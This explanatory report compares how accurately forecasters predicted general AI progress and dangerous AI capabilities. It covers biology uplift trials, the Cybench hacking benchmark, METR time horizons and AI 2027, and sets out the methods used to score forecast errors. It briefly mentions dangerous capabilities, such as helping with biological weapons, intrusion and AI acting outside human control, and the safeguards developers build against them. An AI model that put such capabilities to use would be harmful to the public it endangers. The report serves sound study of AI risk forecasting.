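# Did forecasts of dangerous AI capabilities err in the same way as forecasts of general AI progress?

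## What is being compared and how forecast errors are measured

Most participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test only after 2030, but a model had done so by April 2025. Forecasters in a later survey by the same institute, described in Parry, Williams and colleagues' *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, instead overestimated AI, expecting it to help beginners in a real laboratory far more than a trial then measured.

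Both surveys concerned large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They are part of a fairly new practice in which researchers ask people to attach dates, scores or probabilities to things AI systems might do, then compare the answers with what happens. Errors matter because protections against misuse take time to build. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, estimates that the filters developers now use to block weapons-related requests probably took teams of engineers months to develop. A developer who relies on a forecast that predicts a dangerous ability too late may have a dangerous model before it has the filters. If the forecast overestimates what the model can do, the developer imposes restrictions too early, and the model refuses questions from some legitimate scientists.

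A general capability forecast covers mathematics, coding or broad tests of knowledge and reasoning. A hazard forecast covers a dangerous capability, which is an AI system's ability to do something that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon, breaking into computer networks or acting for long periods outside human control. The two differ more in how a skill is used than in the skill itself. For example, software engineers and intruders both look for flaws in programs, so a hacking test can closely resemble a coding test. The two kinds of forecast differ more in biology, where much of the danger depends on people's manual skills.

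The forecasters are usually specialists in the subject or superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts in tournaments. Each question is resolved by deciding what the outcome was, under rules set in advance. Even with such rules, outcomes can be hard to determine. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast developments during 2025. One question was whether the developer OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could persuade people. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list of risks that April, so the question was never resolved. Epoch AI also had to correct the year's best score on a test of simple computer tasks from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis.

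### What a hazard forecast can be judged on

The easiest outcome to check is a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for AI systems. Anyone with access to a new model can run the same benchmark on it, which is why most resolved AI forecasts are about benchmark scores. But a score covers only what is on the test, and it depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out a model's best performance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. In biology, for example, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the common benchmarks test factual knowledge and short tasks on a screen, but not manual skill or whether a beginner can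 get an expert answer from the model.

Uplift is how much better people do a task with AI than without it. Researchers measure it by giving one group the AI system and another group an ordinary alternative, such as a search engine, and comparing the results. METR notes that such a trial measures a combination of the model's maximum ability and the participants' skill in using it, which beginners may be slow to acquire.

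*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists conflicting uses of the word "uplift" among leading organisations. The research organisation RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI, while the UK's AI Safety Institute ties uplift studies to harmful tasks that bad actors might carry out. OpenAI has used the term for improvement from one model version to the next, with no human participants in the comparison. Even under a single definition, uplift can be reported as an absolute difference or a ratio. If 5 people in 100 succeed without AI and 10 in 100 succeed with it, uplift is five percentage points or twofold, and a forecaster can be close on one measure and far off on the other.

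A hazard forecast can also predict whether a developer will announce that a model has reached a danger threshold, a level of capability that triggers stronger safeguards. Large developers define these thresholds in their published safety frameworks. A company may be uncertain whether a model has reached a threshold and announce that it has as a precaution. OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having reached the "High" threshold in biology while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections before it had determined whether the model required them, and kept the option of removing them later. Forecasters therefore had to predict the companies' caution as well as the models' abilities.

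A hypothetical case shows how far test scores, measured help to users and developers' declarations of danger can diverge. Suppose the best score on a written virology test is 50%, forecasters expect the next model to score 70%, and it scores 90%. Researchers then give the model to 100 beginners and only a search engine to another 100. Forecasters expect 25 people in the AI group and 5 in the other to complete a laboratory task, but the actual numbers are 6 and 5. The developer cannot rule out that the model would help a more determined user, so it announces that it will treat its danger threshold as reached. Forecasters had given this announcement a 40% chance. They underestimated the test score and overestimated how much the model would help beginners, but it is hard to say that their 40% forecast of the announcement was wrong.

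### Four measures of error

The most direct measure is the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. If a forecaster gives 10% to a score above 70 and the model scores 75, the measure is 10%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* partly uses this measure to report the results of the institute's 2022 tournament. Superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3%, and specialists 8.6%, to the gold-medal performance that AI systems reached at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. These probabilities are comparable only between questions with similar answer options, because a forecaster who spreads belief evenly over twenty bands gives 5% to the result whatever it is.

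Errors in milestone forecasts are most naturally measured in years early or late. If the median forecast is 2031 and the event comes in 2027, the forecast was four years too late. This measure can be biased when the record stops at a fixed date. Suppose forecasters place ten milestones in 2030, and three have happened by the end of 2026. Those three forecasts were at least four years too late, but the other seven can't be scored yet, because those milestones might arrive in 2030 or in 2045. A tally of settled cases would show three misses in one direction and none in the other, whatever the forecasters' real tendency. The virology milestone is vulnerable to this bias because it is one of several capabilities in its survey that most experts placed between 2030 and 2040. Forecasts of the score on a stated day largely avoid the bias, since the actual score can fall on either side of the forecast.

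Yes/no questions call for the Brier score:

(p − outcome)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 30% scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 if the event happens and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Squaring the error rewards forecasters for reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes the probability is 30% can expect an average score of 0.21 by reporting 30%, compared with 0.25 by reporting 10%.

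The Brier score has two weaknesses for comparing hazard forecasts with general ones. First, it does not show whether a forecast was too high or too low. A 30% forecast for an event that happens is too low and a 70% forecast for one that does not happen is too high, but both score 0.49. Second, it barely distinguishes between small probabilities. If a disaster does not occur, forecasts of 1% and 0.1% both score almost zero, although one forecaster thought the disaster ten times more likely.

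For scores and other quantities, the pace ratio compares the improvement that happened with the improvement that forecasters expected:

(actual − start) / (forecast − start)

If a score starts at 20%, is forecast to reach 50% and actually reaches 65%, the ratio of actual to forecast progress is 45/30, or 1.5, so the forecast was too low. An actual score of 35% would give 0.5. In the invented virology case, the ratio for the test is 40/20, or 2. For the trial, using the search-engine group's result as the start gives 1/20, or 0.05. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) applies a similar multiplier to the project's own scenario of rapid AI progress, with 1 meaning exactly on pace.

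The pace ratio is sensitive to the starting value. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems, had a best score of 55% when the survey analysed by Epoch AI launched. OpenAI's o3 model then raised it to 71.7%, and the organisers updated the reference figures some weeks after the survey's launch. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 88% and the result was 80.9%. The pace ratio is 0.78 if counted from 55% and 0.56 if counted from 71.7%. Both ratios show that the forecast was too high, but the second implies a much larger error.

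Quantities that grow by doubling need another adjustment. One example is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Suppose it starts at one hour, forecasters expect it to reach four, and it reaches sixteen. The ratio of actual to forecast growth is 15/3, or 5, when measured in hours, but 4/2, or 2, when measured in doublings. Counting doublings is fairer when steady progress means steady doubling.

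The pace ratio also misleads when scores start near the top of a test, because they have little room to rise. If a score starts at 80% and is forecast to reach 90%, even a perfect result gives a ratio of only 2. A perfect result would give a ratio of more than 12 if the score started at 2% and the forecast was 10%. Using this measure to compare an old, nearly solved mathematics test with a new and difficult hacking test would therefore make the hacking forecasts look worse for reasons unrelated to the forecasters.

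Converting scores to log-odds reduces the problem. The odds of a score are the right answers divided by the wrong ones, so 80% is odds of 4 and 95% is odds of 19. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(score / (1 − score)). They stretch the scale near both ends, where a few points can represent a large change in the failure rate. The three invented cases below have the same pace ratio in percentage points.

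| Start | Forecast | Actual | Pace ratio in points | Pace ratio in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 65% | 1.5 | 1.45 |
| 80% | 90% | 95% | 1.5 | 1.92 |
| 90% | 96% | 99% | 1.5 | 2.44 |

In the last row, forecasters expected wrong answers to fall from 10 in 100 to 4, but they fell to 1. Log-odds reflect that difference, but they also magnify noise. A move from 98% to 99% counts for about as much as one from 33% to 50%, yet on a test of 200 questions it amounts to two more right answers. Log-odds also do not help if faulty questions put the true ceiling below 100%. Epoch AI cites estimates that 5 to 10% of SWE-bench Verified questions are faulty. A forecast of 88% therefore had very little room to be too low, so the fact that it was too high is weak evidence of over-optimism.

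### Bias and bad luck

Events with a 30% chance should happen about three times in ten, so when one happens, it doesn't necessarily mean the forecaster made a mistake. Forecasts are biased if their errors tend to go in the same direction over many questions. The simplest check is to subtract the average forecast from the share of events that happened. If four events each had a forecast of 30% and three of them happened, the difference is 0.75 − 0.30, or +0.45, so the forecasts were too low on average. Four questions are too few to rule out luck. But if ten independent events each had a 30% chance, seven or more would happen only about once in a hundred tries, so a result like that is better explained by bias.

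Forecasters can also be biased about one subject and not another, or biased in opposite directions. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament underestimated AI on several tests and overestimated climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Some of these errors would have cancelled out in an average over all the technology questions. Errors in hazard forecasts could cancel out in the same way if one pooled test scores with measured uplift.

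The one-in-a-hundred figure assumes that the ten events are independent, and in AI they seldom are. Suppose all ten depend on whether a single new training method works, and the forecaster gives that a 30% chance. There is then a 30% chance that all ten happen together, and if they do, the forecaster has made one error rather than ten. Something close to this happened when o3 appeared. Besides its effect on SWE-bench Verified, it raised the best score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, from 2% to 24%. A forecaster who had not foreseen o3 would have been too low on both coding and mathematics for the same reason. METR observes that benchmark scores appear highly correlated across domains, so if a hacking score and a mathematics score both beat their forecasts in the same year, they provide less evidence than two independent results would.

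Grouping the forecasts differently can therefore change the result. Of the 15 numerical predictions that the AI Futures Project graded, seven concerned computing power. Averaging all 15 put progress at 75% of the predicted pace, while averaging within categories first gave roughly 65%. The project preferred the lower figure because it considers computing power less central than its share of the predictions would make it. Averaging by category also keeps one cluster of related predictions from dominating the result. Adding more forecasters does not solve this problem, because the error that the virology survey's 46 experts and 22 generalists shared about one milestone is still a single outcome.

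## Forecasts of mathematics, coding and general benchmark progress

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, opened a contest to forecast AI systems' best scores on four benchmarks. His research group offered prize money through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accurate probabilities, and asked for forecasts of the scores at the end of June in each of the next four years. Two of the benchmarks tested language models. MATH, which the group had built, contains competition mathematics problems, and MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in subjects ranging from history to medicine. Of the other two, one tested whether a system could recognise objects in images altered to fool it, and the other tested whether it could recognise actions in short videos.

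The best MATH score was 6.9% when the contest began, and the forecasters' central estimate for June 2022 was 12.7%. The actual score was 50.3%, so the gain was about 7.5 times the forecast gain in percentage points, or 3.9 times in log-odds. On MMLU they expected 57.1% and the result was about 68%. Both results fell in the far tails of the forecasters' probability distributions. The video score was also somewhat higher than forecast. The altered images were the only one of the four benchmarks on which progress was slower than forecast, and the difference was small.

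The miss on MATH was partly bad luck, because the 50.3% result came out on the day the question closed. But forecasters had not expected a score just over 50% until June 2025, three years later, and Steinhardt had found even that forecast surprisingly high. Hypermind's interface also limited how much uncertainty forecasters could enter on some questions. Eli Lifland, who took part, later thought there was a 40% chance that a wider distribution would have brought the MMLU result inside his 90% interval, but very unlikely that it would have helped on MATH. Steinhardt had separately paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record, for a forecast of the 2026 MATH score, made with a tool that had no such limits. The 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

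The forecasters had very little data to extrapolate from. In 2021 the only MATH results came from two early language models, GPT-2 and GPT-3, and neither attempt had the model write out its reasoning step by step, a technique that later raised scores. Other benchmarks might have been a better guide. On LAMBADA, a word-prediction test, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the first paper. A forecaster who had considered such cases would probably still have put the median forecast for MATH well below 50%, but would have given much more probability to a large jump.

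### The 2022 tournament

The next large set of forecasts came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with 169 superforecasters and specialists. It included 172 questions about threats to humanity and related trends, and the institute has analysed the 38 with known outcomes. Four of those were about AI's test results: MATH and MMLU again, the reading-comprehension benchmark QuALITY, and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

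| Outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All three benchmark scores were significantly higher than participants had anticipated, and the Olympiad gold came earlier. On average, the superforecasters had assigned a probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred, and the specialists 24.6%. The specialists did better in every row of the table.

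The specialists' advantage on AI questions did not extend to the tournament as a whole. Across the resolved questions, superforecasters and specialists answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. One reason may be that specialists overestimated progress in green technology by more than superforecasters did. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median specialist expected $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The specialists also expected almost twice as much carbon capture as the superforecasters, whose forecast was already far too high. Since the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and green technology, their better AI forecasts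 may partly reflect general optimism about new technology.

The green technology errors also rule out the simplest explanation of the AI errors, that the participants disliked predicting change of any kind.

Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of all forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, which gave weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule but not that it beat trend extrapolation. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. AI benchmarks in those years did not fit either description. A no-change rule would have predicted that the MATH score would stay the same, and extrapolating a trend requires more than the one or two early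 results that forecasters had in 2021. Extrapolation is a stronger baseline for METR's time horizons, because that series goes back to 2019.

The tournament's organisers had also hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose views on long-run dangers to trust. But the correlations between accuracy on the resolved questions, such as the one about MATH, and beliefs about catastrophic risks by 2100 were all close to zero.

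### Forecasts for 2025 that were too high

By 2025 some forecasters expected very fast progress, and several of them overestimated it. The clearest example is *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario in which AI automates coding and then AI research during 2027. Progress in 2025 was roughly 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. The project had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best result was 74.5%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which gives a pace ratio of 0.19. Respondents to the 2025 AI Digest survey also overestimated scores on the same benchmark.

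The measures behind the 65% figure varied widely. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than the scenario predicted for leading companies. Growth in computing power was mostly on pace. Progress in time horizons at an 80% success rate was 1.04 times the predicted pace when compared with a central trajectory from the project's model, and 0.66 times when compared with the curve the project originally published, which contained an error. Most of the scenario's qualitative predictions also held up, including that coding agents would start working more like employees and that assistants for everyday errands would struggle to find users.

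Progress at 65% is still fast, because the scenario describes one possible path, and a very fast one. Greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that time horizons had been doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 days historically. A forecaster who extended the long-run trend into 2025 would therefore have guessed too low. Greenblatt had earlier seen reasonably compelling arguments for a much larger jump, to a horizon of eight hours at 50% success by about August. OpenAI's GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes, almost two doublings short.

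Lifland's forecasts erred in both directions. His 2021 forecast for MATH was even further from the result than the Hypermind consensus, and he later helped write *AI 2027*.

He and his colleagues have since changed their minds again. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, started from METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI itself. They calculated that, if this was right, AI was already speeding up AI research as much as the scenario had predicted it would five months later. They now all expect AI to surpass the best human researchers in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Daniel Kokotajlo, previously the most bullish of them, had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%. The new calculation doesn't change the grade for 2025, and it rests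 on much less certain evidence than a test score, since METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

### Time horizons in 2026

Most of the forecasts about software that can be checked in 2026 use METR's time horizons. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, which are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs each model on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. In simplified form the curve is:

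p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a human expert needs for a task, p(t) is the model's chance of success, and β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the chance is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the chance is 80%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, and that a model usually finishes them several times faster than a person would.

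The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked a standing panel, between April 20 and May 11, 2026, to forecast the longest 80% horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The best published figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That exceeded the public's median forecast and, measured in doublings, was about 90% of the growth that the experts had expected by December. With more than seven months left in the year, the forecasts had almost no chance of being too high.

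Some of this error probably came from the starting figure. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, publishes only after the model is public, and skips some models, so the best published horizon can lag behind what existing models can do. Panelists who took 1.5 hours as the current state of the art started from a partly outdated figure.

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, made a similar error in January. When the best 50% horizon was about five hours, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40. This was slightly above the 2019 trend, which pointed to a little under 20. In February METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and by March Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, considered the forecast much too conservative. The measurement was very uncertain, with a 95%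 interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra put more weight on the 19 software tasks estimated to take a person more than eight hours, 14 of which Opus 4.6 had solved at least once. On the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra raised the forecast to a guess of more than 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it by December.

METR published new measurements on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), along with a task suite that included much longer tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the length of the tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. In METR's original data, which covered 2019 to 2025, it doubled about every seven months.

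If a work week means 40 hours and the new suite is comparable with the old one, Cotra's January median of 24 hours was moderately too low. Growth from 5 to 40 hours is three doublings, while the median implied 2.3, so the pace ratio is about 1.3. The result would fall near the 80th percentile of the January forecast. Cotra may have overcorrected after being surprised, because the March guess of more than 100 hours would now look too high unless another model does much better before the year ends.

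All of these comparisons depend on METR's time horizons, and METR warned in May that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Its January suite had 31 tasks that were supposed to take at least eight hours, but METR had timed people on only 5 of them and relied on estimates for the rest (METR, 2026). A reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tested. Forecasts of how fast horizons double are therefore easier to check than forecasts of a particular number of hours.

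Some doublings of the time horizon are harder for AI than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty rises very little between 2 and 30 minutes, and fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This does not much affect the forecasts made in 2026, which began above an hour. It matters more for projections that use growth rates from the years when models' time horizons were between 2 and 30 minutes.

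### Mathematics ran ahead in 2026, but logistics did not

In January, Cotra had also chosen two milestones in each of five areas, giving one about an 80% chance of being reached by the end of 2026 and a harder one about 20%. Cotra scored them in August with help from two AI models and concluded on Planned Obsolescence that mathematics was clearly well ahead of the forecasts. The easier mathematics milestone was to solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, where several AI systems scored 42 out of 42. The harder one was to write, from scratch, a paper that a top journal or conference could publish. By then, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with formally checked proofs, but several people doubted that the agents could explain the results well enough to write the papers, so Cotra counted this milestone as met only in spirit.

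Progress in games was a little ahead of forecast. Anthropic's Fable finished a Pokémon game in about 50 hours, but agents were still well short of a top player at the card game *Slay the Spire*. Video and logistics were roughly on track. Cotra could not establish whether an agent could organise a child's birthday party. Every part of the planning seemed within the models' reach, but no one had documented an agent doing the whole thing. Cotra thought organising a 100-guest wedding was clearly far off because agents' reliability and judgment were weak.

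Cotra judged that, overall, AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than expected. The number of milestones reached only weakly supports this. Five forecasts of 80% and five of 20% imply about five successes by the end of December, or about three by mid-August at an even pace. About four had happened by then, counting the mathematics paper and a simple computer game that AI could probably have made, and one extra success in ten could easily be luck. Cotra also noted that milestones that are easy to specify tend to be easier for AI, so this set may overstate general progress. In January, several people whose views Cotra respected had thought the forecasts somewhat too bullish.

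Scores on Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark also rose rapidly. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% on Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark. OpenAI had funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems, which could have inflated the score, but GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the problems that Epoch AI had withheld. OpenAI then reported a score of 98% for GPT-6 Astra. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that by September 2026 AI had solved every Tier 4 problem at least once and Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated. Tier 4 can therefore no longer show whether forecasts underestimate future progress.

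Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) built its successor, *FrontierMath Erdős*, from 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026. They gave five AI systems $300 per problem to prove or disprove them. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the other four scored zero. Outside that test, though, AI or people relying heavily on it solved dozens of open problems in a few months, by djbinder's (2026) count in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*. These include the Riemann hypothesis, which an Anthropic employee proved with internal Claude models in November.

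AI could prove the Riemann hypothesis even if a model scored 3% on a set of 68 chosen problems, but the two results would resolve different forecasts. Someone forecasting whether AI will solve any famous problem by a certain date has to consider every problem that anyone might try, with any model and any budget, while someone forecasting a score on the 68 problems can ignore nearly all of that. The Olympiad question in the 2022 tournament was more like the first kind, since any company could enter a system and one success was enough. Forecasters can easily underestimate the chance of an event that could happen in so many ways, even if they have a fairly good idea of what a typical model can do.

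### Well-specified tasks and ordinary work

METR's November report also covered work that a computer can't easily mark. In one exercise, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, METR rated newer models "borderline above the bar" on test design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from feedback on its attempts, has driven much of the progress in mathematics and coding because a computer can check the answers. It is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm.

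*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) bases a broader objection to the fast forecasts on this gap. It compared them with data from OpenAI and Google on the tasks their own staff give to AI. At 80% success, horizons projected from general benchmark scores were 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as Google's. For the original *AI 2027* scenario, the ratios were 111 and 114. On these figures, a prediction of how much office research AI could do alone would have been far too high if it relied on the forecasts.

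They are not good measures of error in the forecasts themselves, though. The scenario predicted time horizons on METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and on those its pace was between 0.66 and 1.04 in 2025. METR had long cautioned that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result. Much of Naam's gap therefore comes from applying a forecast to work it did not cover. That is still a practical problem, because people often want to use forecasts this way.

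### Who forecast, how far ahead and about what

The four numerical forecasts below all had horizons of less than a year, but their pace ratios range from 0.19 to 7.5. The last two rows show growth in doublings and use the latest available results because the target date is still a few weeks away.

| Forecaster and subject | Lead time | Forecast | Result | Pace ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind forecasters, MATH | 9–10 months | 12.7% | 50.3% | 7.5 |
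| AI Futures Project, SWE-bench Verified | A few months | 85% | 74.5% | 0.19 |
| Cotra, 50% time horizon | 11 months | 24 hours | About 40 hours by November | 1.3 |
| Expert panel, 80% time horizon | 8 months | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May | 0.9 with over seven months left |

Forecasters evidently made large errors even over short periods. Their errors about AI were more uniform over longer periods. The 2022 tournament's forecasts for the three benchmarks and the Olympiad were all too low, and the contest's forecast of when MATH would pass 50% was too late. But people made nearly all of those forecasts in 2021 and 2022, before the advances in language models that would have changed their minds. Forecasts made in 2025 for several years ahead might err differently, and most of them can't be scored yet.

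Superforecasters were more cautious than AI experts in 2022, but not in their 2026 forecasts of METR's time horizon. Their forecast for the end of that year was slightly higher than the experts', and their median date for an 80% time horizon of eight hours was 2028, two years earlier than the experts'. People who followed AI closely also did not err consistently in one direction. The AI Futures Project overestimated software progress in 2025, and Cotra underestimated progress a year later.

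The subject seems to matter more. All the mathematics forecasts above with clear outcomes were too low, whoever made them. Some software forecasts were too low and others too high. Cotra's forecasts for logistics were about right, and the Hypermind forecasters were too optimistic about altered images. Automatic marking may help explain why mathematics progressed so fast, but it can't be the whole explanation, because a computer also marks SWE-bench Verified. However, forecasts there had little room to be too low.

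These comparisons can't separate the effect of the subject from the effects of the forecaster and the date, because all three changed from one exercise to the next. The mathematics forecasts of 2021 came from paid generalists with almost no data, and the software forecasts of 2025 came from a small group with a detailed theory of rapid progress. A fairer comparison would need the same people to forecast results on several kinds of test, at the same time and for the same target date.

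## Hacking, coding and mathematics tests forecast by the same people and the same model

In the AI Digest survey, the same people forecast the best scores AI systems would reach by the end of 2025 on five benchmarks, one of which was a hacking test. This allows a fairer comparison between subjects. The forecasters' general optimism or caution affects all their forecasts, so differences between their errors are more likely to come from the subject.

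The survey reported in *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) ran from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025, and had 421 respondents after the data were filtered. Most of them came through X and the newsletter of AI Digest, a site that publishes explanations and demonstrations of AI. Every question was optional, and between 345 and 380 people answered each benchmark question.

According to Epoch AI, the respondents were mostly junior and expected a lot from AI. Of the 73% who reported professional or academic experience in the field, four in five had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. A group like this might overestimate AI on everything, so its average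 error is weak evidence about forecasters in general. The differences between its errors on the five tests are more informative.

### Five benchmarks, one of them about hacking

The hacking test, Cybench, has 40 tasks from four professional "capture the flag" competitions, in which contestants find and exploit flaws in computer programs. The fastest human team on each task took between 2 minutes and almost 25 hours. The organisers asked about the "unguided" score, for which a model must complete each task without hints about the intermediate steps.

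Of the other four, SWE-bench Verified tests coding and FrontierMath tests mathematics. OSWorld consists of simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document. METR's RE-Bench has seven open-ended problems in machine learning research. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting code and a score of 1 matches an expert's reference solution, so a system can score above 1 by beating that solution.

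| Benchmark | Start | Median forecast | Result | Pace ratio in points | Pace ratio in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.06 | – |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.74 | 1.93 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.35 | 1.37 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.02 | 1.01 |

Forecasts for Cybench were the furthest off on either scale. Of the four benchmarks scored in percentages, respondents expected Cybench scores to rise the least, by 27 points, but they rose by 47, almost as much as OSWorld scores. Respondents expected SWE-bench Verified scores to rise by 33 points, and they rose by 26. The ratio of actual to expected gain was therefore about 2.2 times as high for hacking (Cybench) as for coding (SWE-bench Verified).

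This result comes from only one hacking test, Cybench. If each of the five benchmarks had been equally likely to produce the largest miss, Cybench would have had a one-in-five chance of doing so. Respondents also underestimated progress on OSWorld, which has no particular connection with danger. Some of them expected its tasks to demand a lot of visual skill, but a system can do many of them without looking at the screen. OpenAI lists AI self-improvement among the dangers it tracks, so RE-Bench could count as a second test of a dangerous capability, and the median forecast for it was almost exactly right.

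Two of the results are also less certain than they look. The RE-Bench score comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and other, untested leading models might have scored higher. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so its final score partly measures performance on a different test.

The gap between hacking and coding also appears among some of the best individual forecasters. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that, among 413 respondents, three of the project's staff ranked 10th (Jonas Vollmer), 16th (Thomas Larsen) and 41st (Daniel Kokotajlo). They did especially well compared with other respondents on Cybench, a hacking test, where expecting fast progress helped them. Vollmer did worst on SWE-bench Verified, and Larsen and Kokotajlo did worst on RE-Bench, in each case because they expected too much progress.

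Ajeya Cotra, who came third, wrote on Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts had been too high on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. Across the whole survey, though, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate on the five benchmarks as those who expected them later.

### How o3 changed the starting points

OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, while the survey was open. Of the 413 ranked respondents, 138 answered before the announcement and 275 after it. The FrontierMath median of 40% combines both groups' forecasts, and it is accurate only because the groups erred in opposite directions. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was around 30 points below the result before the announcement and around 10 points above it afterward. That puts the earlier median near 11% and the later one near 51%.

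The pace ratio for the first group's forecast is more than 4, counted from the 2% that the group knew about. The ratio for the second group is about 0.6, counted from o3's 24%. The first group repeated the error that forecasters had made about mathematics in 2021 and 2022, while the second expected the jump to continue. Epoch AI's writer had also expected too much, predicting in May 2025 that the score would clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year. The 24% may also have been too high a starting point, since it came from OpenAI's internal testing, and the best score Epoch AI obtained for o3 was about 18.7%.

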